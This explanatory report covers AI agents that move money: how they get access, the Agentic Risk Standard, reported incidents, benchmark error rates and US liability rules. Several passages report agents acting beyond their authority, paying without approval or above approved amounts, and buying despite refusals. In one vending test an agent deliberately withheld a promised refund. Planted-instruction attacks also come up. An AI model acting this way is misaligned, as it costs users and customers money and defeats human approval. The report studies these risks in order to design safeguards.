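# Financial safeguards when AI agents move money: unauthorised transfers, misexecuted trades and undelivered purchases

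## How does an AI agent come to control money, and what can go wrong?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending a message, placing an order or making a payment, with some independence. The user is the person or firm the agent acts for, and the provider is the business that offers the agent's service and is responsible for it. In 2026 several large American companies began letting agents use cards and accounts. The brokerage Robinhood went furthest. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported in September that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers were getting access to a trading agent, and that over 150,000 had already opened accounts for agents under an earlier, more technical version. Agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day for each of those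 accounts, so the figure probably counts more than completed trades.

Some of the mistakes such agents make cause easily measured financial losses, such as a transfer the user did not want, a trade carried out wrongly, or a payment for something that never arrives. The most detailed proposal for dealing with these losses is the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), published in *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026). It is a set of rules for holding, releasing and repaying money when an agent does a job.

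### Ways of handing over spending power

The crudest way is to give the agent the user's bank password. The agent then logs in as the customer and can do whatever the customer could, including move the whole balance. Most banks require a human to log in but have trouble enforcing this. Unnamed sources told Mills (2026), writing in *Scoop*, that agents were already working inside customer accounts at major American banks. The sources said many of the banks could not tell whether the customer had directed the agent's actions, and some had tracked agents that phoned call centres or appeared to act without instructions. The evidence that agents acted without instructions is thin. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had seen no "rogue AI agents" on its platforms, though it has begun blocking outside agents. Most banks now offer or are moving towards read-only access, which lets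 an agent look at an account without touching the money. Budgeting apps such as Quicken have had this kind of access for some time.

In May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect an outside agent to a brokerage account through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software (Robinhood, 2026). The agent can trade only with money the customer puts into a separate account. Robinhood notifies the customer of each trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. In September Robinhood added ready-made agents that accept plain orders such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". They also accept standing instructions, called Loops, to trade whenever certain conditions hold or to look for opportunities overnight. Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time and can choose whether it must ask before every trade. The trading platforms eToro,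 Public and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents.

Agents that shop usually pay with a substitute card number. With Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, the agent fetches a virtual card number at checkout, and the customer either approves each purchase in an app or sets a monthly limit. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, the user first reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then confirms with a fingerprint, a face scan or something similar. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the card network issues a token only after this approval. The token is a stand-in number with its own security code and expiry date, and neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number.

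The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet controls it with a key, a long secret number that signs transfers. Any person or program with the key can spend everything in the wallet without going through a bank. Hua and colleagues describe how x402, a payment protocol for the web, uses signed payments. A program requests a page or service, and the server replies with its payment terms. The program repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and the server checks and settles the payment before supplying the page or service, all without needing a human. One simple precaution is to keep little money in the wallet. PayBox, launched in July by the cryptocurrency payments company MoonPay, works on this principle. The user loads a wallet from a bank account or with cryptocurrency, and a Claude or ChatGPT agent spends from it. Fortune (2026) compared the arrangement to an agent carrying a purse.

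On most of these routes, a company can require the user to approve each purchase. But this removes much of the point of having an agent, and Wagman (2026) predicts in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that it will not last, because an agent that must ask every time is only a faster checkout button. If users approve an instruction instead of each payment, nobody checks the payments before they go out. Robinhood's card already allows this, and its terms make the customer "solely responsible" for what the agent buys, though the law on unauthorised payments may also apply.

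### The service fee and the entrusted funds

Suppose a user pays $30 in advance for an agent to write a market report. If the report never comes or is useless, the user has lost $30 and some time. The $30 is the service fee, the price of the job, and the agent never handles any of the user's other money.

A currency exchange requires the agent to control more money than the fee for the service. In an example from Hua and colleagues, a user called Andy wants to change ten US dollars into Canadian dollars. He offers a fee of $0.50, but the provider asks for $2 and they settle on that. The agent must also control the $10 before anyone can check the result, so Andy has $12 at risk. Hua and colleagues call funds entrusted in this way "principal".

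The gap between the fee and the possible loss widens with the size of the job. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines an agent told to convert $10,000 by the end of the day. The agent misreads the parameters, places a leveraged bet (one made with borrowed money) that nobody asked for, and loses all the money. If the fee were also $2, refunding it in full would return one five-thousandth of the user's capital. With leverage, the loss can exceed the sum the user handed over.

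A user can read an agent's report before the provider gets paid, but in an exchange the agent has to spend the money before anyone can compare the result with the instruction. Hua and colleagues argue that users who cannot cap their losses will sensibly limit agents to low-stakes work.

The distinction concerns only the money an agent holds, and a user can lose more than that. Hua and colleagues class tax filing as a job that exposes only the fee, but they also point out that a wrong filing can bring penalties and an audit. A refund of the fee would leave the user with most of these later costs. Shopping exposes more than the fee, because the price of a pair of shoes is entrusted money while the agent controls it, even if the agent's own service is free.

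### Three failures and their neighbours

Hua and colleagues identify unauthorised transfers, misexecuted trades and non-delivery after prepayment as failures whose harm is naturally measured in money. They also include leaked credentials when the damage can be measured directly. They contrast these with biased outputs, defamation, privacy harm and psychological harm, which also hurt people but have no agreed monetary value. If an agent sends $900 to the wrong account, the starting figure for the loss is $900, but if it publishes a falsehood about someone, the parties must first argue over how much the damage to that person's reputation is worth.

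In this report, an **unauthorised transfer** is a transfer outside what the user allowed, though legal definitions can be narrower. For example, a user asks an agent to pay a $140 electricity bill, and the agent also pays a $900 invoice that it found in the same inbox. Ordinary fraud looks much the same on a bank statement, but if a thief steals the password and empties the account, the agent had no part in it. A transfer can also be both fraudulent and unauthorised in this sense. If an outsider plants text in an e-mail or on a web page and the agent follows it as if it came from the user, the user's own agent sends money that the user had not allowed it to send. It makes sense to include such cases, since users need an agent with access to their money to resist these tricks.

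**Misexecution** means carrying out a trade differently from the instruction. For example, an agent told to buy $200 of Ford stock might buy 200 shares, which at $12 a share would cost $2,400. This differs from an ordinary market loss. If the agent buys exactly $200 of Ford and the price falls by a tenth, the user loses $20 even though the agent followed the instruction. Robinhood warns customers in its disclosures that agents may misinterpret instructions and that their strategies may perform poorly, and it leaves customers with the risk of both. While the customer bears both kinds of loss, nobody has to distinguish them. Any rule that repays misexecution but not market losses must do so, which is hard when a Loop is told to look for opportunities overnight, because that instruction gives very little to check a trade against.

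**Non-delivery** is the failure to supply a good or service that someone has already paid for. Examples are the $30 report that never comes and a parcel that never leaves the shop after an agent has paid for it. In the parcel case, the missing money is entrusted funds, and the fault may be wholly the merchant's. If the shop was a sham from the start, the user has suffered both fraud and non-delivery. If the report arrives as ordered but the user has lost interest in the subject, that is only a change of mind, and the provider has still earned the fee. Similarly, a payment that the user allowed on Monday and regretted on Tuesday was still authorised, because the permission that counts is the one in force when the money moved.

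Some bad results fall outside the three failures. Wagman describes a family holiday with a budget of $5,000, for which an agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly drops the checked bags. Wagman treats all the payments as authorised, since they stayed within the spending authority and every merchant delivered what the agent had ordered. That seems doubtful for the flights. If the user named the weekend, they did not authorise a ticket for another one, even though the card company can't know that. The hotel is harder to classify, because a user who never mentioned the distance to the beach has a complaint about the agent's judgement, which none of the three failures covers.

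### Whether the money can come back

Whether a user can recover money lost through an agent's mistake can depend on how the agent paid. A cardholder can usually dispute a payment for some months, and the card issuer can then take the money back through the card network (a chargeback). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that purchases through the wallet keep the card's existing protections for "eligible disputes", but this leaves open how many of an agent's mistakes are eligible. Once the other side has received a wire, a direct transfer from bank to bank, the sender's bank can ask for the money back but normally cannot take it. Instant payments arrive within seconds at any hour and are generally final by design. Usually no operator can reverse a confirmed blockchain transfer, so the user depends on the recipient's goodwill. The issuers of some dollar-backed tokens can freeze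 them, but a freeze does not by itself repay anyone. A user who finds the error at the end of the month may therefore still be in time if the agent paid by card, but is probably too late otherwise. Even a chargeback only moves the loss, often to a merchant who may have done nothing wrong.

### Four safeguards from older trades

When nobody can reverse a payment, protection has to be in place before the money moves. Other industries have long had established ways of doing this, and Hua and colleagues build the ARS from them.

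Escrow is money that a third party holds and releases only when agreed conditions are met. Online marketplaces use it to protect buyers from sellers who do not deliver, with the platform holding the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. Escrow needs a settlement rule, fixed in advance, that determines who receives the money after each possible outcome.

A deposit, or collateral, is money or assets that the provider locks up and can lose if its agent fails. Traders post a similar deposit, called margin, with a clearing house. The clearing house stands between buyer and seller so that a default by one does not ruin the other.

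An underwriter is a third party that agrees to cover a defined loss in return for a premium. Performance bonds in construction are similar. A surety company guarantees the contractor's work and is liable to the client if the contractor does not finish. The contractor normally buys the bond, whereas under the ARS the user pays the premium.

Reimbursement is the money the user receives after a covered loss, usually up to a limit. It can come from the provider's deposit, the underwriter or both.

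Hua and colleagues compare these industries by who bears the remaining risk: the insurer or surety in construction, the clearing house in financial markets, and the platform's escrow account in online marketplaces. The last entry is imprecise, because an escrow account can return only the money in it. Escrow is enough for the market report, where the $30 can stay in the account until the report arrives. For the $10,000 exchange, the agent has to take the money out to do the job, so the ARS adds the deposit and the underwriter for such jobs.

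## How often do agents move money wrongly?

There seems to be no published count of how often AI agents send money wrongly, or of how much their users lose. Reporters have described individual cases and bank staff have described what they see in customers' accounts, but nobody has compared either with the number of payments that agents make. Researchers have measured failure rates in tests that use invented tasks and money.

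### Agents inside bank accounts

Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among the banks trying to contain outside agents in October 2026, Mills reported for the news site Axios. In most cases the customer had supplied the login. A day later, Mills said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that many customers had given a username or password to an agent the bank had not vetted. Sharing a login this way breaks most banks' rules, but it is not itself a loss, and the agent may have done exactly what the customer wanted.

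Some agents did appear to go beyond their instructions. Mills's sources gave no figures for accounts, transactions or losses in these cases, and they did not claim that any of these agents had moved money. The story is good evidence that agents have reached the accounts, but it gives almost no idea of how often agents misuse them.

The banks might struggle to count the errors even if they wanted to, since many of them, according to Mills's sources, cannot tell whether an agent is following the customer's instructions. Similarly, a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). If a user asks for running shoes and the agent buys sandals for $90, the bank sees an ordinary $90 card payment. It learns of the mistake only if the user complains, and some users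 will blame the agent for purchases they merely regret.

Merchants can't see the instruction either. TechRound cites a survey by The Payments Association, a British trade body, in which 58% of UK online merchants believed that agents had already bought something through their systems. The figure is a rough guide to how widely agents shop, since the merchants were partly guessing, and it doesn't show how many purchases were wrong.

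### Cases with a known sum

In February 2025 the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. In under ten minutes Operator had bought a dozen and paid for delivery, charging Fowler's card $31.43, according to The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). The transfer was clearly unauthorised, since Fowler had only asked Operator to compare prices. Operator was also supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI acknowledged the failure and promised better safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol*, which does not mention a refund.

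A year later a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde, built by the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, gave away all its holdings of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency token traded mostly for speculation. A stranger on social media had asked it for 4 SOL, another cryptocurrency, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus. According to SolanaFloor, the agent tried to send tokens worth about $300, in line with its earlier small gifts, but sent about 53 million tokens, then valued at $441,000. Pash said, according to DEXTools, that a session reset had wiped the agent's memory of its balance, so it mistook the whole holding for newly bought tokens. Nobody had hacked the agent, which was responding to the stranger's plea and got the amount wrong through its own error.

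The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes, and the blockchain offered no way to reverse the transfer. Lobstar Wilde's loss is hard to determine. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, valued the tokens at roughly $250,000, little more than half SolanaFloor's figure. The recipient got only about $40,000 for them, because there were too few buyers to absorb such a large sale at the quoted price. An insurer that had promised to repay "the loss" could therefore owe about $40,000 or eleven times as much, depending on how the contract valued the tokens.

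The evidence for other large losses is weaker. A blog post, *The AI Sent to Work Alone Returns with a $6,500 Bill* (2026), describes an agent that ran up a $6,531 bill for rented computing power in May 2026 while its user was away. Sujith's *OpenClaw agent bought an $8000 tutorial by mistake* describes an agent that was looking for learning materials and bought more than $8,000 worth of courses. Sujith calls this case confirmed, but the source is a Reddit post. Both stories are plausible, since each agent could spend money and had loosely worded instructions, but they are too poorly documented to use as data.

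Counting entries in an incident database would not help much in estimating how often agents move money wrongly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI and uses AI to summarise them. The summary in OECD's *AI Agents Bypass Smartphone Security, Causing Financial Harm* (2025) refers to users who lost money, but the AI-written reason for the event's classification states that no actual harm occurred and discusses emotional disconnection, apparently a different subject. Even an accurate database would mostly contain cases that somebody found interesting enough to publish, such as a columnist's $31 eggs. Most people who receive the wrong shampoo probably return it or keep it without publicising the mistake.

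Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, have come closer to a controlled field trial by letting agents run real vending machines and choose the stock, prices and suppliers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines with more than $14,000 in sales and over 500 users. In later trials that included newsrooms, people talked the agent into giving away stock, and losses passed $1,000, according to the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025). Futurism reports that one newsroom agent bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. The sales and loss figures cover different machines and periods, so dividing one by the other would not give a valid loss rate. Many of the customers were also trying to make the agent fail, which few customers of an ordinary shop would do.

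### Unprompted errors in a simulated bank

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7, on payments that nobody was trying to sabotage. The agents worked as staff in two simulated banks and could consult customer accounts, loan agreements and correspondence. They received the whole assignment at once in 25 tasks, and in the other 25 they worked with a simulated manager who supplied information, approved or refused payments and sometimes changed the instructions. Each model tried each task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts.

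An attempt passed only if the agent got everything right, including the records and messages. Pass rates ranged from 34% to 55% on the one-step assignments and from 36.5% to 44% on the tasks with Tan. Not every failed attempt sent money to the wrong place. In 173 of the one-step attempts, the agent made the right decision but left some of the required work undone, which may delay a payment without losing the money.

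Rupawalla checked whether the payments matched the approvals for nine of the tasks with Tan. The agent was supposed to get approval for a specific amount before paying. The table covers only the attempts in which the agent paid or took another action that needed approval.

| Model | Attempts that went ahead | No prior approval | More than approved | Less than approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
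| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In total, 41 of the 255 attempts (16%) broke the approval rule, but not all of these caused a loss. Five were underpayments by Sol. The customer owed $33,953.34 on a truck loan, and Sol paid exactly that, but the approval was for $33,973.81. Sol should have had the approval corrected, but the customer lost nothing. Excluding these five, the rate is 14%. Some of the 31 payments without prior approval may also have been harmless, if Tan would have approved the same amount a moment later. Other errors were clearly costly. In one attempt, Gemini transferred $51,800 when it had authority for only $43,650, even though it could see that a revised request was still pending.

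Approval checks would not have caught every error. In a task about returned payments, the agents charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts, and all four models did so at least once. In 23 of those attempts, the customer ended up $344.20 short. In five of eight attempts at another task, Opus paid two suppliers everything they were still owed instead of the authorised instalments, an excess of $21,320 each time. When the agents had to divide $40,000 among three business partners, they paid out the right total in the wrong shares in 15 of 32 attempts. Checking the total would not have revealed this error, which gave one partner $165 too much at the expense of the other two.

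Grok never broke the approval rule, but it double-charged the customer in all eight attempts and got the partners' shares wrong in seven. A single error rate per model would not show such differences. Grok also played Tan for all four models, and Rupawalla acknowledges that using a common simulator does not rule out bias. Rupawalla keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders cannot rerun the test without access.

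### Wrong baskets and hasty purchases

Tests of shopping agents usually measure whether the agent finished with the right goods, and many of the failures cost the shopper nothing. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tested models that anyone can download. Gemma4-26B succeeded on 59% of direct purchases but only 27% of tasks that required a little exploration. GPT-OSS succeeded on 59% and 42%, respectively. One agent ran out of turns in 63% of its trials without completing the basket, which would waste a user's time but not their money. The study also compared each basket with the one requested to detect excess purchases, which a simple success rate does not distinguish from failures to find the product.

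*ShopSimulator* (2026) analysed failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4 and found that nearly 80% of the errors at the buying step were purchases made without confirming the details or despite the user's explicit refusal. This is a share of errors, so it doesn't show how often purchases go wrong. If 10 out of 100 purchases went wrong, about 8 would be of this kind; if 50 did, about 40 would be.

In 27 of 69 failed GPT-5 runs analysed in *Shopping Companion* (2026), the agent assumed a product had a feature, such as being "pet-safe", without confirming it on the product page. In another 11, it combined goods from different shops, although the user's voucher required them to come from the same shop. The first mistake can leave the user with a useless product, while the second may cost only the discount.

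Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents bought meals or building services from other agents. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. They measured the result for each customer as

utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer required and 0 otherwise. They set the value at twice the average price of the goods. If a meal costs $11 on average, the right meal at that price therefore earns $11 of utility, no meal earns nothing, and the wrong meal loses $11.

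Agents did worse when they had more search results to choose from. When the list grew from three businesses to a hundred, total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Utility falls when an agent buys the wrong meal, overpays for the right one or buys nothing, so these percentages do not measure money lost. Bansal and colleagues also found that every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, giving a fast response 10 to 30 times the advantage of a good one. A user whose agent takes a mediocre first offer may overpay every week even if every transfer is authorised. One small model, Qwen3-14b, made excessive purchases with no apparent criteria and sometimes stopped before paying for anything.

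### Agents that run the shop

An agent working for a seller can cost other people money while serving its own user well. Andon Labs' main test of this is a simulated vending business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which the agent runs the business for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's final account balance, averaged over five runs.

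In a vending test, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer called Bonnie a $3.50 refund for an expired Snickers bar and never sent it, according to Claude World. Its reasoning shows that this was deliberate, and at the end of the year it listed refund avoidance as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. In a competitive version of the test, Claude Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The rate of unpaid refunds can't be calculated from that total without knowing how much customers were owed.

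GPT-5.1 made the opposite mistake and was too trusting. Futurism reports a case in which it paid a supplier before receiving a specification of the order, which exposes a buyer to non-delivery.

*StoreBench* (2026) tested agents in a simulated online shop and found that withholding refunds could also hurt the seller. The agents often offered a partial refund, the customer refused it, and the deadline passed. The shop then paid a fine and lost more than a full refund would have cost. *StoreBench* lists this among the three main ways the agents lost money, but it gives a frequency for only one of the others, buying too little stock, which happened in 178 of 693 trials.

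### Planted instructions and outside pressure

The rates above come mostly from tests without an attacker. Earlier security research focused on instructions that outsiders plant for an agent to obey. AgentDojo (2024) is a well-known example, but the agents it tested are now long out of date. In January 2026, *FinVault* argued that financial agents still lacked a dedicated security test that followed an attack through to its consequences, and proposed one. Magentic Marketplace also includes planted instructions, along with fake awards, invented reviews and false warnings about competitors.

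It makes sense to report failures caused by attacks separately from ordinary errors, because their frequency depends partly on how many people are attacking. If an agent obeys one planted instruction in ten, a user who meets ten a day will soon lose money, while a user who never meets one loses nothing this way. Ordinary errors, such as misreading an invoice, happen whether or not anyone is attacking the agent.

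*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 cases involving trading, credit advice, wages and prices, and counted how many of the agents' actions broke a rule. When nobody asked them to break a rule, the agents did so in 10.1% to 29.5% of their actions, depending on the model. The range was 7.7% to 43.1% when the user asked them to, and 7.8% to 48.1% when another party pressed them. Many of these violations, such as misuse of private data, have no obvious monetary cost.

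An agent that refuses to break a rule when asked may still break it unprompted. All eight models refused when a user openly asked them to exceed a limit on risky investments, but two of them exceeded it in more than 90% of cases when given only a target for returns. A provider that tested its agent only against malicious requests would have missed this problem.

### From a failed test to a loss

The error rate in Bank-World's approval tasks was 14%, excluding harmless underpayments. At that rate, agents would make more than four million bad transactions a day on Robinhood alone, and somebody would surely have noticed. Bank-World was never meant to predict the error rate on a real platform. Its tasks deliberately combine missing information, changed instructions and late approvals, while most real payments are more routine, like an electricity bill due on the same day every month.

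The sums in a test are also invented. The overpayment reached $21,320 because Rupawalla wrote a task with large invoices. With invoices a tenth of the size, the same mistake would have cost a tenth as much and the failure rate would have been the same. Tests that score each attempt as pass or fail count a $20 error the same as a $20,000 one.

Bank-World relied on the agent to check for approval, so an agent could pay before anyone had approved the payment. A real bank could set its payment software to refuse any transfer without a matching approval, which would stop all 36 unapproved payments and overpayments in the nine tasks. A bank may also flag an unusual recipient or cap the amount, and people sometimes get money back after a mistake. A bank's checks would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer, because it went straight to a blockchain.

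Real conditions can also be harder than a test. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that the vending agents did worse in real shops mainly because human customers created "all of these strange scenarios". The customers in the simulation were AI. So there is no safe way to convert a test rate into a loss rate, or even to assume that the real rate is lower.

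### The figures an insurer lacks

To price cover for an agent's mistakes, an insurer starts with the expected loss per payment, which is the chance of an error times the average loss after any recovery. If the average error costs $200 and the user gets half of it back, the expected loss is one cent per payment when one payment in 10,000 goes wrong, and ten cents when one in 1,000 does. None of the cases or tests described here could show which error rate is closer to the truth. Hua and colleagues had to assume failure rates when they simulated the ARS.

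The insurer would need a count of all the payments agents made, including the successful ones, sorted by size and type of job. It would also need a count of errors under one definition, with the user's instructions kept so that someone could check each error. The average loss would not be enough, because a few cases like Lobstar Wilde's could cost more than thousands of wrong grocery orders. Records of refunds, chargebacks and returned transfers would show how much of the money came back.

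Insurers also assume that most of their customers won't make claims at the same time, which may not hold for agents. The 15 wrong divisions of the $40,000 in Bank-World came from two models, Gemini and Grok, but all 15 sent the partners the same wrong amounts. If thousands of users gave such a task to agents built on these models, they could all make claims at once, and the insurer could face large losses even if the average error rate were low.

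Past experience may also go out of date quickly. In late May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors, though it earned less. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the newer Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier misbehaviour. An insurer that had based its premium on Opus 4.8 would have had less than two weeks of relevant data before the provider could switch to a model that behaved differently.

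## Who pays today when an agent makes a transfer its user did not want?

A user tells an agent to pay a $200 electricity bill, and the agent sends $2,000 to the wrong payee. The user still owes the electricity company $200, so the mistake has cost the full $2,000. The recipient normally has no right to keep a mistaken payment, but may have spent it or may not reply. If the recipient does not return the money, the loss falls on the user, the bank or the agent's provider. Who pays depends mainly on the kind of account the agent paid from and how the agent got access to it.

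### US bank accounts

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the US federal rules that implement it, cover most electronic payments from a consumer's bank account, including debit card payments and transfers through a bank's app. They leave most of the loss from an unauthorised transfer with the bank. The legal definition of an unauthorised transfer is narrower than "a transfer the user did not allow". Someone other than the consumer must have initiated the transfer "without actual authority", and the consumer must have received no benefit from it (Regulation E, eCFR).

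The $2,000 payment seems to meet both conditions, since the user allowed only $200 and got nothing for the money. But if the consumer gave someone an "access device", such as a card or a PIN, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised unless the consumer has already told the bank that the person may no longer make them. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) lists a username and password as an access device, so a user who shares a bank login with an agent has probably given it an access device.

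The exception applies even when the other person exceeds the authority they were given. A customer who lets a family member or co-worker make transfers is "fully liable" in that case, according to *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation E. If the user had asked a sister to pay the bill and she had made the same mistake, the user would have lost $2,000. The law firm Goodwin considers the position largely settled for AI agents too. According to its *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, users are responsible for whatever a person or an AI agent does with a login they have shared, unless they had already told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures.

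The fact that an AI agent is not a person probably does not help the user. Regulation E defines a person as "a natural person or an organization", in the text reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, and software is neither. If the agent is only a tool, like a web browser, then the user made the transfer, and the definition of an unauthorised transfer covers only transfers by somebody else. If the provider made the transfer, the exception for those to whom the user gave access applies, because the provider is an organisation. The official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, support the first view. They describe a program as the "tool" of the person who employs it, and generally hold that person responsible for the results.

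Users have a better argument if the agent was never supposed to make payments. The CFPB's comment concerns customers who hand over an access device and also grant authority to make transfers. Someone who gave a budgeting agent a password only so it could view the account did not grant that authority. But the exception mentions only the access device, so the bank could reply that sharing the password was enough for the exception to apply.

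The CFPB counts a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. The user also has a strong case if a thief steals the password from the provider's servers, because the user gave access to the provider, not the thief. Planted instructions are harder to classify, because an outsider who hides a false invoice in an e-mail never has the password but tricks an agent that does. The bank could argue that the agent exceeded its authority, while the user could argue that the outsider initiated the transfer by fraud. Neither the definition of an unauthorised transfer nor the CFPB's comments settle this.

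Section 909 of the Act requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. This helps the user less than it seems to, because a customer who honestly explains that an agent sent the money gives the bank most of the proof it needs, even if the bank itself saw only a normal login.

Some lawyers still expect banks to pay. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warned in January that banks "may unwittingly find themselves underwriting the risk" of agents' mistakes, because Regulation E makes them liable for unauthorised transfers and other errors. That worry is reasonable for thefts and read-only agents, but the exception looks clear enough to protect the bank in the case of the $2,000 payment. Regulation E also requires banks to correct an "incorrect" transfer, but that applies if the bank's own system turned $200 into $2,000, not if the bank sent exactly what the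 agent requested.

If a customer types "$200" and an outside agent sends $2,000, the customer could bear the loss, but the bank might bear it if its own AI assistant made the mistake. Under the CFPB's comments, consumers are not liable for erroneous transfers that a bank's employee initiates. An AI assistant is not an employee, but it is the bank's own system, and the customer could argue that the bank carried out the instruction incorrectly.

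### Notice, limits and investigations

When a transfer is legally unauthorised, how much the customer pays depends mostly on how quickly they report a lost or stolen access device. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* caps the customer's liability at $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the loss or theft, and at $500 if they take longer. A customer who doesn't also report an unauthorised transfer that appears on a statement within 60 days after the bank sends the statement can face unlimited liability for later transfers that a report would have prevented.

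Suppose a thief steals the login and sends $2,000 on Sunday, and the user learns of the theft on Monday. If the user tells the bank by the end of Wednesday, the user pays $50 and the bank pays $1,950. The user would still pay only $50 for this transfer after reporting on Friday, because the money left before the two days ran out. But if the thief sends the $2,000 on Thursday and the user reports the theft on Friday, the user pays $500, provided the bank can show that an earlier report would have stopped the transfer.

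Carelessness does not raise these limits. Under CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, even a customer who writes a PIN on the card keeps the protection. The customer owes nothing unless the bank has provided the three disclosures listed in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*: a summary of the customer's liability, contact details for reporting a problem, and the bank's business days. America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics* notes that the limits are maximums, so a bank or credit union may charge less or nothing.

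Notice matters even more to someone who uses an agent, because it ends the exception for people with access. Suppose the agent sends $2,000 to the wrong payee at noon, the user phones the bank at one o'clock to withdraw the agent's permission, and the agent sends another $2,000 at two. The user would probably bear the first loss, and the bank most or all of the second. Disconnecting the agent in the provider's app may stop the second payment, but the exception continues until the bank has notice.

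Under section 1005.11 of Regulation E, the customer has 60 days from the statement to dispute an error. The bank then has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits the account within those ten business days, and up to 90 for some payments, including debit card purchases in shops and transfers from abroad. It may hold back $50 of the credit if it has good reason to believe the transfer was unauthorised. A user who disputes the agent's $2,000 payment might therefore have most of the money back for several weeks and then lose it. If the bank takes the credit back, it must keep honouring cheques and preauthorised payments for five business days without charging overdraft fees, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers*.

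### US credit cards

If the agent pays with a credit card, the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z apply instead. Section 133 of the Act limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, with no two-day deadline. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder receives no benefit.

Actual authority is what the user told the agent it could do, which in this case was to pay the electricity company $200. Implied authority covers whatever the job naturally requires, which might include paying a $2 processing fee. Apparent authority comes from what the user has led others to believe. If the user gives the agent valid card details, a merchant who receives them may reasonably assume that the agent can use the card, and cannot see the $200 instruction.

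American courts faced a similar problem long before AI agents. In *Martin v. American Express* (Alabama, 1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and said he had allowed charges of up to $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held that the $50 limit did not apply because the cardholder had voluntarily let the associate use the card. The official comments to Regulation Z now contain the same rule and give family members and co-workers as examples. Goodwin concludes that apparent authority "arguably" covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. On that view, the user owes the card issuer the full $2,000.

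A user can give the agent a virtual card with a spending limit set with the issuer, instead of the ordinary card number. If the limit is $200, the issuer should decline a $2,000 payment. If it let the payment through anyway, it could hardly argue that it believed the agent was allowed to spend that much.

Credit card users can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that never arrived as agreed, whether or not the agent had authority to pay. In practice the merchant usually bears the loss. This could help if the $2,000 bought something, but less so if it paid somebody else's genuine electricity bill. Card networks also promise cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorised payments. *Agentic AI Payments*, a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade body for American retail banks, discusses these promises alongside the possibility that the statutory limits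 do not protect users of agents. However, the promises are voluntary and, like the statutory limits, cover only unauthorised payments.

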